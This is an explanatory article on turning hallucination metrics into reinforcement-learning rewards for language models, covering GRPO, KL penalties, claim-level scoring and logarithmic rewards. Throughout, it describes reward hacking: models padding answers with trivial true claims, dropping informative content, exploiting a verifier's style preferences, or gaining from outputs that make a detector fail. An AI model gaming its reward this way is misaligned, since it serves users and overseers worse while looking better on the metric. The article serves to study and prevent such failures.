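# Hallucination metrics as reinforcement learning rewards: logarithmic rewards and reward hacking

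## What do hallucination metrics measure, and what does a reward do in training?

A hallucination is a statement in a language model's output that the source text or the available evidence does not support. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for detecting such statements, includes an example in which a news item reports that the American activist Phyllis Schlafly has died aged 92, but a summary of it gives her age as 87. A hallucination metric automatically scores how well an output avoids such errors. Researchers use these metrics to compare finished models. Some also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a number for each, and shifts toward the outputs that received high numbers. What the metric counts and what it leaves out then both affect what the model learns to write.

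### Faithfulness and factuality

Whether an output is supported depends on what it is checked against. Faithfulness is agreement with a given source text, such as the article a model has to summarize, while factuality is agreement with evidence about the world. An output can have either one without the other.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, describe a news article that mentions Barack Obama and also mentions the office of President of the United States, but never connects the two. A journalist who knows the background writes "President Obama" in the summary. The job title is correct, so the summary is factual. The article never supplies it, so the summary is unfaithful, and on the definition in that paper it contains a "factual hallucination". (The opposite case is easy to construct: if an article gets a date wrong,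 a summary that repeats the date is faithful and false.)

Maynez and colleagues asked trained annotators to judge one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Under a strict faithfulness test, which counts anything the article doesn't support as a hallucination, 76.9% of the summaries by the BBC's own journalists contained one. The rate was this high because those sentences introduce the articles and often include background that the body does not repeat. The best of the four summarization systems in the study, all weak by current standards, wrote faithful summaries 26.9% of the time. Including its summaries that were unfaithful but true raised that share only to 34.7%. A strict faithfulness test therefore penalizes some harmless background knowledge, but most of what these systems added was wrong.

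Researchers disagree about which standard to apply. Maynez and colleagues accept background information added to a summary if it is true and improves the summary. *TRUE* compares a text only with its source, on the ground that truth "in the real world" depends on what the judge knows and believes. It also uses "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" as synonyms, so a paper's title doesn't reliably show which property its metric measures. Factuality metrics also rely on a reference text, but a larger one. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) check whether a chosen body of knowledge (Wikipedia, in their main experiments) supports a statement. They don't try to settle whether the statement is true in an absolute sense.

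### Two families of metric

One family of hallucination metrics uses a textual entailment classifier, which estimates whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. To score a summary, the classifier takes the source as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis, and returns a single probability p that the source supports the summary. A p of 0.95 indicates high confidence that the source supports the summary as a whole, not that 95% of its statements are correct.

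These classifiers are useful but far from perfect. *TRUE* measured how well each metric separates consistent from inconsistent texts, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation. A large entailment classifier averaged 81.5 over nine datasets, which means it would score a random consistent text higher than a random inconsistent one about four times in five. Accuracy fell when the source was longer than about 200 words. The metrics also missed small errors in otherwise accurate text. For example, one source explained that "philately" is the English version of a French word, but the generated text called it a French word, and all three of the best metrics misclassified it. A single probability for the whole text also doesn't show which part is wrong.

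Claim checkers make up the other family. They split an answer into short claims and verify each one separately. FActScore is the best-known example, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of it, names its two steps atomic fact generation and atomic fact validation. An atomic fact is a short statement that carries one piece of information, so "Marie Curie was a physicist born in Warsaw" contains two. In the automatic version of FActScore, a language model extracts the facts, a search component retrieves passages from the knowledge source, and a language model judges whether the passages support each fact. If an answer contains T checkable claims and the evidence supports F of them, then

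factual precision = F / T.

Precision is a finer-grained measure than an all-or-nothing verdict. Min and colleagues show two biographies, one with a precision of 66.7% and one with 10%. A judge who required every detail to be right would give both zero.

The formula rests on three assumptions that suit biographies better than most writing: that whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, that the source does not contradict itself, and that all claims matter equally. Under the last assumption, a correct birthplace fully offsets a false claim of a criminal conviction.

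Min and colleagues also report that their automatic checker came within 2 percentage points of the human score. That figure describes averages over many answers, where wrong verdicts in one direction cancel wrong verdicts in the other. Training uses the score of each individual answer, and the cancelling helps much less there. Min and colleagues themselves caution that the checker is not perfect in individual judgments. (Claim checkers are also much slower than classifiers, which matters when training calls for a score on every sample.)

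### One training step

In reinforcement learning, the language model is a policy, written π. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y, which it generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reward r is a number given to a finished answer. It only makes some of the answers that the model already produces more likely and others less likely, without specifying what the answer should have said.

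Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for training a model with rewards. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* to train a model on mathematics problems, and it works the same way when the score comes from a hallucination metric.

A step starts with sampling: the current policy writes G different answers to one prompt (Shao and colleagues used 64). The scorer gives each answer a reward. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer, which in the group-average form is

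Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r),

where mean(r) is the average reward of the group. Suppose that four answers to "Tell me about Marie Curie" have factual precisions of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.6 and the advantages are +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The update raises the probability of the answers with positive advantages and lowers that of the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Shao and colleagues also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. Here the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages become roughly +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) applies GRPO to factual accuracy in long answers without this division. The choice affects how much a small difference in score changes the model.

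With or without the division, the advantages depend only on differences between rewards within the group. Adding 10 to all four rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. If all four answers score 0.3, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, even though all the answers are bad. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes this point about any reward that gives most of a group the same score.

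The signal is also coarse because a reward that arrives only at the end of an answer gives every token the same advantage. If an answer scores above its group average, training makes its false sentences more likely along with its true ones. Training relies on many samples to correct this, since false sentences should appear more often in low-scoring answers.

GRPO also limits how far one update can go. Let π_old be the copy of the policy that wrote the samples, and let ρᵢ be the ratio π(yᵢ | x) / π_old(yᵢ | x), which starts at 1 and moves as the update changes the policy. GRPO clips this ratio to a band from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, say, making a good answer more than 20% likelier than before earns no further credit in that step. Written for whole answers, the full quantity that training maximizes is

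average over i of min(ρᵢ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, unlike π_old, which the algorithm keeps updating. The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities to every output, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty; Shao and colleagues used 0.04.

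The penalty is needed because the reward measures only part of what makes an answer good. The starting model can already write fluent prose that addresses the question, but a factual precision score does nothing to preserve that ability. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret et al., 2023) describes the danger as a summarizer "forgetting" how to summarize. Its method predates GRPO but uses the same loop of generating, scoring and updating. Unlike GRPO, it uses a second network to predict the expected reward as the baseline, and it makes the KL penalty part of the reward rather than a separate term.

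The penalty is optional. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) removes it from GRPO to leave the model freer to explore. When the penalty is used, it applies to any move away from the reference model, whether the move makes the policy's answers more accurate or only raises their score.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

People who train a model on factual precision want answers that are informative and to the point as well as accurate. The precision score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for that broader goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, calls the difference between the true objective and the proxy a "proxy gap". In its account, the problem starts with compression. An evaluator maps many different behaviours onto the same score, so training on that score does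 not favour the good ones among them.

Reward hacking, in the broad sense, means raising the proxy reward without the improvement it was meant to measure. The model doesn't have to intend this, because training reinforces outputs that score well, including some that are worthless.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the problem. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. Omitting a room does not always cause such a reversal. A reward that counts the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen never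 puts two fixed cleaning plans in the wrong order, though it may treat unequal plans as equal.

That reassurance no longer holds once policies can act at random, as a language model does when it samples its answers. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all such policies, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank policies identically or one of them is constant. For any hackable pair, some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, but training might never make that change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test closer to practice, under which hacking has occurred if the trained policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. This test is narrower than the broad sense of the term, because it doesn't count a model whose score rises while its answers stay exactly as useful as before.

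Precision penalizes an answer's errors but not its omissions. Min and colleagues give a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Chen and colleagues give an extreme example, in which one answer states a single correct fact (F / T = 1/1 = 1) and another states fifty, all correct (F / T = 50/50 = 1). Most readers would want the longer answer, and it is much harder to produce without a mistake, but with precision as the reward, both answers receive the same advantage in a GRPO group.

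If the long answer contains two errors, its precision falls to 48/50 = 0.96. In a group of just these two answers, the average is 0.98, so the one-fact answer gets an advantage of +0.02 and the answer with 48 correct facts gets −0.02. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, these advantages become +1 and −1. The update makes the one-fact answer more likely and the informative one less likely.

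A shorter answer raises expected precision only if the claims it leaves out are more likely to be wrong than the ones it keeps. If every claim had the same 95% chance of being right, expected precision would be 0.95 at any length. In practice, the riskier claims tend to come late. Min and colleagues found that precision dropped toward the end of a biography in all three systems whose output they checked by hand, probably because a text opens with well-documented details such as nationality and profession, and because early mistakes lead to later ones. A model that stops after the opening sentence therefore usually keeps its safest claims.

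## How does a hallucination score become a reward?

Researchers trained summarizers on hallucination scores years before GRPO existed. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, gave a news summarizer a reward from an entailment classifier. The classifier took a human-written summary as the premise and each generated sentence as the hypothesis, and the reward was the average entailment probability. (Using the whole article as the premise worked less well.) Very short sentences scored misleadingly high, so Pasunuru and Bansal multiplied the average by the length of the generated summary divided by that of the human one. This removes the advantage of a three-word summary, but the factor has no upper limit as written, so a summary twice as long as the human one doubles its score. Training raised the average entailment score only slightly,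 from 27.2% to 29.0%.

Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, studied summaries of chest X-ray reports. A program recorded which conditions, such as pneumonia, the generated summary and the radiologist's summary each reported as present. The factual reward was the share of conditions on which the two agreed. Missing a case of pneumonia therefore lowered the reward as much as inventing one, which is not true of factual precision. With this reward, a score that combines precision and completeness rose from 55.9 to 65.9 on reports from Stanford's hospital. Rewarding word overlap with the radiologist's summary, without checking facts, raised it to 63.2.

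Chest X-rays suit this method because they have a short list of possible findings and a human-written summary to compare against. A question such as "Who was Marie Curie?" usually has neither, so a claim checker first has to find the claims in the answer.

### Checking claims during training

Like FActScore, VeriScore extracts claims, looks for evidence and judges each claim, but it searches the web instead of Wikipedia and tries to extract only verifiable claims. The original program does most of its work one item at a time, including reading the answer sentence by sentence, and takes about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta cut this to less than 5 seconds by sending all the sentences to the extractor together, running the searches in parallel and verifying the claims in one batch. Their training run used about 4,000 prompts with four answers each. Scoring those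 16,000 answers one after another would take about 22 days at the old speed and 22 hours at the new one. The faster checker still used 32 H100 GPUs, as many as the model updates did. They used the original VeriScore for the final evaluation, partly to see whether the model had merely adapted to the version used in training.

Checking the whole answer at once is faster than splitting it into claims. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) collected web pages for each prompt before training. A language model then read each answer once, alongside the most relevant passages, and looked for contradictions. This was two to four times faster than their VeriScore setup. It is also more lenient, because an invented detail passes if no passage mentions it. VeriScore would count that detail as unsupported, but it would also count a true claim as unsupported if the search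 found no evidence for it.

### Rewards from a model's activations

Another approach uses a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, instead of looking anything up during training. Activations contain some information about whether a statement is true, and a small classifier called a probe can learn to extract it. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google.

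They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, label the claims in Gemma's answers, then trained probes to predict the labels. One probe locates claims and a second estimates how likely each is to be a hallucination. If the estimate is high, the policy receives a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Further probes, also trained on Gemini's labels, score the retraction or correction. This score, multiplied by ratings for legibility and staying on topic, is the reward for the attempted repair, not for the original answer.

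During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma as it processes the policy's text. If they read the policy's own activations, training could change those activations to raise the reward without making the text more accurate. The policy could still learn to write inaccurate text that earns a high reward from the frozen copy's activations. Prasad and colleagues saw no sign of this, but say longer training might produce it.

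The full system, which also picks the best of 32 attempted repairs, produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained policy making fewer errors unaided, 35 came from inserting repairs while the answer was still in progress, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the repairs themselves. The trained policy made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not reduced errors by saying less. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, against an estimated $344,064 for using Gemini with search. Gemini also graded the results, using the same prompts and tools it had used to label the probes' training data. Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand, but a mistake that Gemini makes consistently could affect both the reward and the evaluation.

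### Combining the verdicts

With F / T as the reward, a single correct fact scores as well as fifty. One remedy is to add a measure of completeness. In the version that Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, describe, VeriScore combines precision P = F / T with recall R = min(F / K, 1), where K is the number of correct claims expected for that kind of question. The score is

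F₁ = 2PR / (P + R).

If K is 20, an answer with a single correct claim and no others scores 0.095, and an answer with 48 correct claims out of 50 scores 0.98. K is hard to choose. VeriScore uses the median number of claims for a whole dataset, so a question that needs three facts has the same target as one that needs fifty. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues considered this too arbitrary and counted supported claims directly.

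None of these formulas distinguishes a trivial error from a serious one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, weight errors by severity. Their models answer questions about satellite and aerial images, and a hallucination is a statement in the model's reasoning that the image does not support. A detector, itself a small language model, reports whether the reasoning contains a hallucination, whether it is factual or logical, and which specific types of error occur. Reasoning with no detected hallucination scores 1. Otherwise the score is

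S = 0.25c + 0.5(1 − m − e).

Here c is 0 for a factual hallucination and 0.3 for a logical one. The severity m of the worst error type runs from 0.2 to 1, and e deducts 0.03 for each additional type, up to 0.10. The bracket cannot fall below zero. A factual error of the highest severity therefore scores 0, and a single logical error of the mildest type scores 0.475.

This score makes up a fifth of the total reward. A correct final answer contributes up to 0.40, improvement through revision 0.20, correct format 0.10, and not spoiling a correct answer 0.10. When the detector finds a hallucination in the first attempt, the model revises that attempt using the detector's feedback. The improvement bonus then compares the two attempts. It is 1 if S rises by at least 0.4, 0.5 if S stays the same, and 0 if S falls by 0.2 or more.

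Because of the bonus, a model that starts with a wrong, hallucinated answer and repairs it completely earns a total reward of 1.00, while a model that answers correctly and without hallucination at the first attempt earns only 0.87 because it has nothing to improve. Since the advantage compares attempts at the same question, the good first attempt can end up with a negative advantage. During training, the hallucination rate of final answers fell from 85–90% to below 10%, but the rate for first attempts fell only from about 90% to about 80%. Liu and colleagues attribute the high first-attempt rate to their deliberately difficult training questions. The bonus may also contribute, but they did not test the system without it.

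The same detector produced both the reward and these rates. The four separate benchmarks measure whether answers are correct, not whether the reasoning is faithful. The average benchmark score rose by 11.6 points for the smallest model and 3.3 for the largest, although the largest model's score fell by 4.6 points on one benchmark.

### Which tokens receive the reward

GRPO gives a whole answer a single advantage, which is a poor fit for errors that occupy only a few words. *BALTO* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) found that, on a benchmark of financial questions, an average of only 2.77% of the tokens in an answer were hallucinated, yet 94.7% of the groups of eight answers contained at least one hallucination. BALTO therefore assigns advantages to individual tokens. A language model extracts and checks the claims, then marks the smallest part of each false claim that makes it wrong. If only the percentage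 is false in "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", only "11.4%" receives the penalty. Each wrong token gets an advantage of −1. Each token in a supported claim gets N⁻ / N⁺, the number of wrong tokens divided by the number of supported ones, and all other tokens get zero. With 4 wrong tokens and 80 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.05, so the advantages sum to −4 + 4 = 0.

Li and colleagues balance the total because penalties alone could teach the model to write less, while a fixed bonus for every supported token could teach it to pad its answers. For the same reason, an answer without errors receives no advantage. In tests with two models on three benchmarks, BALTO had the highest faithfulness every time, by an average of 3.1 points over the best competing method. However, it needs a checker that can find exactly which words are wrong, which is harder than judging a whole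 answer.

The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a different method, VinePPO, which needs only a score for finished answers. It stops partway through an answer and samples several continuations from that point. Their average reward estimates how well the answer was going, and the tokens that follow get credit according to whether the actual result was better or worse than this estimate. Researchers developed VinePPO for mathematics, where checking an answer takes very little work. With a hallucination metric, every continuation would need fact-checking, so sampling four continuations at each of ten points would add 40 checks to every answer.

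### Outputs that cannot be scored

An answer with no checkable claims has a precision of 0 / 0. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues avoid this by using F / (T + 1), where F is the number of correct claims and T is the total, so such an answer scores zero. The extra 1 also lowers the ranking of very short answers. A single correct claim scores 0.5, while 48 correct claims out of 50 score 0.94. This effect shrinks quickly as answers get longer, and 20 correct claims out of 20 score 0.95, slightly more than the 50-claim answer. An output that doesn't follow the required format receives −1, which is lower than any correctly formatted answer can score.

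The remote-sensing reward gives more credit when information is missing. If the detector returns no diagnosis, S is 0.50, so an output that makes the detector fail would score higher on faithfulness than one with the mildest hallucination it can report, which gets 0.475. Such failures should be rare, since the detector returned a readable diagnosis in 98.4% of tests, but training can make rare outputs common if they score well. If a check only tests for contradictions, an answer that says almost nothing gets the full score.

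### Continuous or all-or-nothing?

Chen, Asai and colleagues used their contradiction check as a binary reward, which is 1 if the check finds no contradiction in the answer and 0 if it finds any. They compared this with a continuous reward, the share of claims that VeriScore classified as supported. The results for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, were as follows.

| | Before training | Continuous reward | All-or-nothing reward |
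|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Incorrect short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval (quality of open-ended answers, scored by a language model) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

On long answers, the two rewards reduced errors by similar amounts, but answer quality fell by 12.5 points with the continuous reward and hardly changed with the other. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the continuous reward lowered quality by only about 3 points.

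Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute this to partial credit. Suppose 8 of an answer's 10 claims are correct. Adding ten true but trivial statements raises its precision from 0.8 to 0.9 without correcting either error, while the all-or-nothing reward stays at 0. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When the same verifier read the whole answer but rated it from 0 to 10, the model learned to exploit the verifier's preference for certain styles. A reward with only two values isn't enough, though. Quality still suffered when they converted VeriScore into 1 or 0 with a cutoff at 0.5. Their continuous reward also lacked the relevance check that Meta's researchers had added to prevent this kind of padding, so it was not the strongest continuous reward available.

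An all-or-nothing reward discourages padding but gives the model more reason to leave claims out. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being correct, shortening an answer does not raise its expected precision, but it does raise the chance that every claim is correct. That chance is 0.95ⁿ for n claims, or 60% for ten and 8% for fifty, so cutting an answer from fifty claims to ten multiplies the expected reward by almost eight. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set the KL penalty too low, the model easily earned the reward with brief, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this, so the reward's resistance to gaming depended on a separate term that kept the policy close to its starting point. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops the KL penalty and combines an all-or-nothing accuracy score with a separate score for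 answering the question sufficiently.

Pass/fail rewards are also a problem for long answers, because a model can only learn from a reward that it sometimes earns. If each claim has a 90% chance of being correct, a fifty-claim answer is free of errors about once in 200 attempts. About 96% of groups of eight would then contain no successful answer, and every advantage in them would be zero. (Real errors tend to cluster, so the figures would differ.) *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs* (2026) reports that when medical answers were scored against a list of criteria, only 21 of 6,000 earned anything under a pass/fail reward. Answers that met about 90% of the criteria got zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, accordingly recommends pass/fail rewards for tasks that are naturally pass/fail and that the model already sometimes gets right.

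The experiments in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* avoided this problem, probably because the check was lenient. Training reduced the average number of claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had mostly removed errors. But about five claims per biography were still unsupported, so a reward that required support for every claim would often have been zero.

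An all-or-nothing reward also can't distinguish between answers that pass, so a sparse correct answer and a detailed correct answer both receive 1. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this loss of information on a different task, drawing boxes around objects in images. At the easiest standard, models trained with a pass/fail cutoff matched a model trained on the continuous score, but they fell behind at standards stricter than their cutoff.

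Luo and colleagues tested both kinds of reward as baselines for their own method, on four models and five benchmarks. The two rewards' average F₁ scores differed by less than 0.7 points on every model, and each reward scored higher on two of the four. Both raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by more than 6 points and slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's. F₁ counts supported claims whether or not they are relevant to the question, so it could not detect the loss of quality that Chen, Asai and colleagues found with the continuous reward.

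## What does taking the logarithm of a faithfulness score change?

The simplest reward from an entailment classifier is its score p. Roit and colleagues instead reward their summarizer with log p, the natural logarithm of the score. Their classifier outputs the character 1 (supported) or 0 (not supported), and p is the probability it assigns to 1. A summary with p = 0.9 gets a reward of −0.11, and one with p = 0.1 gets −2.30. The reward has a maximum of 0, at p = 1, and no minimum.

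Factuality rewards can also contain logarithms of two other quantities. A term such as log(1 + F), where F is the number of supported claims, rewards detail, but each further claim adds less. The first supported claim adds 0.69 and the tenth adds 0.10. Other rewards use the logarithm of the model's stated confidence. If the model gives a probability q that its answer is right, its reward might be log q when it is right and log(1 − q) when it is wrong, so an error at 99% confidence gets a reward of −4.6. The reward log p gives no credit for extra detail and doesn't depend on any confidence that the model states.

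### Low scores count for more

The slope of log p is 1/p, so a small rise in p adds more to the reward when p is low. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.69, the same as going from 0.5 to 1. With p itself as the reward, these two improvements add 0.01 and 0.5.

Training compares the rewards of sampled outputs rather than following this slope directly, because it never differentiates the classifier. The logarithm changes that comparison. Suppose GRPO samples four summaries of one article and subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

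| Score p | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage with reward p | +0.35 | +0.30 | −0.10 | −0.55 |
| Advantage with reward log p | +0.91 | +0.86 | +0.27 | −2.03 |

With p as the reward, training makes the summary that scored 0.50 less likely. With log p, training makes it more likely, although the classifier gives it only even odds of being supported. The average of the logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean, which is 0.38 here, so any summary above 0.38 gets a positive advantage. The ordinary mean is 0.60. One very bad summary drags the geometric mean down a long way and makes mediocre ones look good beside it. (The learned baseline that Roit and colleagues use also estimates an average of logarithms.)

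Because log p has no minimum, a single score near zero could outweigh all the others in the group, even if it is that low only because of classifier noise. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) trains a small model to write answers that a stronger model mistakes for its own, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the stronger model does so. To limit the effect of very low scores, the method clips the probability to at least 0.000001 before taking the logarithm, so the reward can't fall below −13.8.

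### Doubtful claims add up

Logarithms turn products into sums. If an output makes n claims, and claim i has an independent probability pᵢ of being right, then the probability that they are all right is the product of the pᵢ, and

log(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ.

Taking the logarithm makes the penalty for a doubtful claim independent of the rest of the answer. Adding a claim with a 50% chance of being right to an otherwise certain answer lowers the joint probability from 1 to 0.5, while adding it to an answer with a joint probability of 0.1 lowers that only to 0.05. The logarithm falls by 0.69 in both cases. Fixing one error therefore raises the logarithmic reward noticeably even when the answer contains several, whereas the raw joint probability barely rises until the model has fixed most of them.

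A logarithmic reward still encourages the model to write less, as an all-or-nothing reward does. If each claim scores 95%, an answer with ten claims receives −0.51, one with fifty receives −2.56, and one with no claims receives 0, the maximum. The logarithm makes the penalty proportional to the number of claims, but adding a claim never increases the reward.

A real classifier may not follow this arithmetic, because its single score need not equal the product of scores for individual claims. In their main experiments, Roit and colleagues also use one-sentence summaries, which leave few scores to multiply.

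### Steady mediocrity beats a gamble

Suppose one policy writes summaries with a faithfulness score p of 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. Its average p is 0.5, but its average log p is −1.20, which is the logarithm of 0.3. A second policy always writes summaries with p = 0.35, so its average log p is −1.05. Training on log p instead of p therefore favours the second policy over the first.

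This happens because the logarithm is concave. Its curve flattens as p rises, so a score above the average raises log p less than an equally large shortfall lowers it. The average of log p can therefore never exceed the logarithm of the average p, a result known as Jensen's inequality. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* uses this inequality to describe its training objective as a lower bound on the logarithm of the average probability.

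Raising a lower bound does not necessarily raise the quantity it bounds, though. Moving from the gamble to the steady policy raises the average log p but cuts the average p from 0.5 to 0.35. This makes log p a hackable proxy for p under Skalse and colleagues' formal definition, because the two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Whether that is a defect depends on what the designer wants. A designer who minds one badly wrong summary more than several doubtful ones may prefer log p's ranking.

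### What stays the same

The logarithm is an increasing function, so it doesn't change the ranking of the outputs. If one summary has a higher p than another, it also has a higher log p. An invented detail that the classifier wrongly scores at 0.99 still earns a reward of about −0.01, close to the maximum of 0.

The top of the ranking matters because unrestrained training pushes the policy toward it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the best-scoring output, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse. It differs from reward hacking because even a perfect reward would cause it. With a faithfulness classifier as the only reward, the policy would collapse onto the same summary whether the reward was p or log p.

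Taking the logarithm is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of summaries only when the faithfulness score p is the whole reward. For example, a designer might add a relevance rating between 0 and 1. With raw p, a summary with p = 0.2 and relevance 0.9 totals 1.1 and ranks above one with p = 0.6 and relevance 0.4, which totals 1.0. With log p, the totals are −0.71 and −0.11, so the more faithful summary ranks higher. The KL penalty is also an added term, so the logarithm changes the result there too.

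### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a penalty of strength β, training maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over outputs y that the policy π writes, and π_ref is the reference model. The best policy has a known formula:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking the logarithm of the formula and rearranging gives

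r(y) = β log Z + β log(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)).

If this replaces r in the objective, the reference model cancels and what remains is

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The policy does not affect the first term. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique best policy.

Roit and colleagues give the reward a weight of 1 − α and the penalty a weight of α. Dividing both by 1 − α changes nothing about which policy is best, so their β is α/(1 − α). With log p as the reward, the exponential undoes the logarithm:

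π\*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · p(y)^((1−α)/α).

The two reported models have α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, so the powers are 9 and 4. The wider search went up to α = 0.8, which gives a power of 0.25. The α = 0.2 model also sampled at a lower temperature, which concentrates probability on likely tokens, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of α. If the reward were p instead of log p, the factor would be exp(p(1−α)/α).

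The two factors differ most at low scores. With raw p at α = 0.2, the factor runs from 1 at p = 0 to about 55 at p = 1, so training can change the relative probability of two outputs by a factor of at most about 55. Suppose the reference model writes a summary with p = 0.01 a thousand times as often as a fully supported one. Under the best policy for raw p, the bad summary would still be about 19 times as likely as the good one. Under the best policy for log p, the factor for the bad summary is 0.01⁴, which would make it a hundred thousand times less likely than the good one. So although the logarithm preserves the order of the scores, it is useful because it nearly eliminates outputs that the classifier scores near zero, even with a moderate penalty.

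Near the top of the scale, the rewards p and log p increase by almost the same amount. When p rises by 0.049, from 0.95 to 0.999, log p rises by 0.050.

### A worked example

Roit and colleagues show a generated summary that reports a fall in operating profits "for the second year in a row", when the article mentions only a recent decline. Imagine a starting model that can write just three summaries of such an article, with invented probabilities and scores:

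- A says that profits fell for the second year in a row. The reference model writes it with probability 0.899, and p = 0.5.
- B says that profits fell. Its reference probability is 0.1, and p = 0.95.
- C says that a company has published financial results. Its reference probability is 0.001, and p = 0.999.

B is the summary a reader would want. C is too general to be useful, though the article clearly supports it. At α = 0.1, the log p factors are 0.5⁹ = 0.002 for A, 0.95⁹ = 0.63 for B and 0.999⁹ = 0.99 for C. Multiplying each factor by the summary's reference probability and dividing by the sum of the three products gives B a probability of 95.8%. The table shows the best policy for four values of α.

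| α | Reward log p: A / B / C | Reward p: A / B / C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.4% / 17.4% / 0.2% | 85.0% / 14.8% / 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 40.5% / 58.8% / 0.7% | 59.5% / 40.0% / 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7% / 95.8% / 1.5% | 13.4% / 85.3% / 1.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.0% / 40.8% / 59.2% | 0.0% / 43.9% / 56.1% |

The logarithm helps against A. At α = 0.2, the policy writes B most often with log p and A most often with raw p. The logarithm does not help against C, which only the penalty holds back. Under both rewards, C has the highest score, overtakes B as the most common summary when α falls to about 0.011, and approaches a 100% share as α approaches zero.

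The penalty can do this only because the reference model rarely writes C. If the reference model wrote C 5% of the time and A 85%, the best policy for log p at α = 0.1 would write C 43% of the time. The penalty preserves the reference model's habits, including any habit of vagueness.

Training may not reach the policy the formula describes, which is the best among all possible probability distributions. A network may be unable to represent that policy, or training may stop before reaching it. Rare outputs also have to be sampled before training can reinforce them, and a group of 64 samples would contain C only about 6% of the time. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which discusses risks from models trained to predict text, says that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance from the reference model.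 It cites a finding that the penalty allowed more proxy reward at the same distance but no more true reward. If that also holds for faithfulness, the distance from the reference model limits C, and early stopping could limit it about as well as the penalty.

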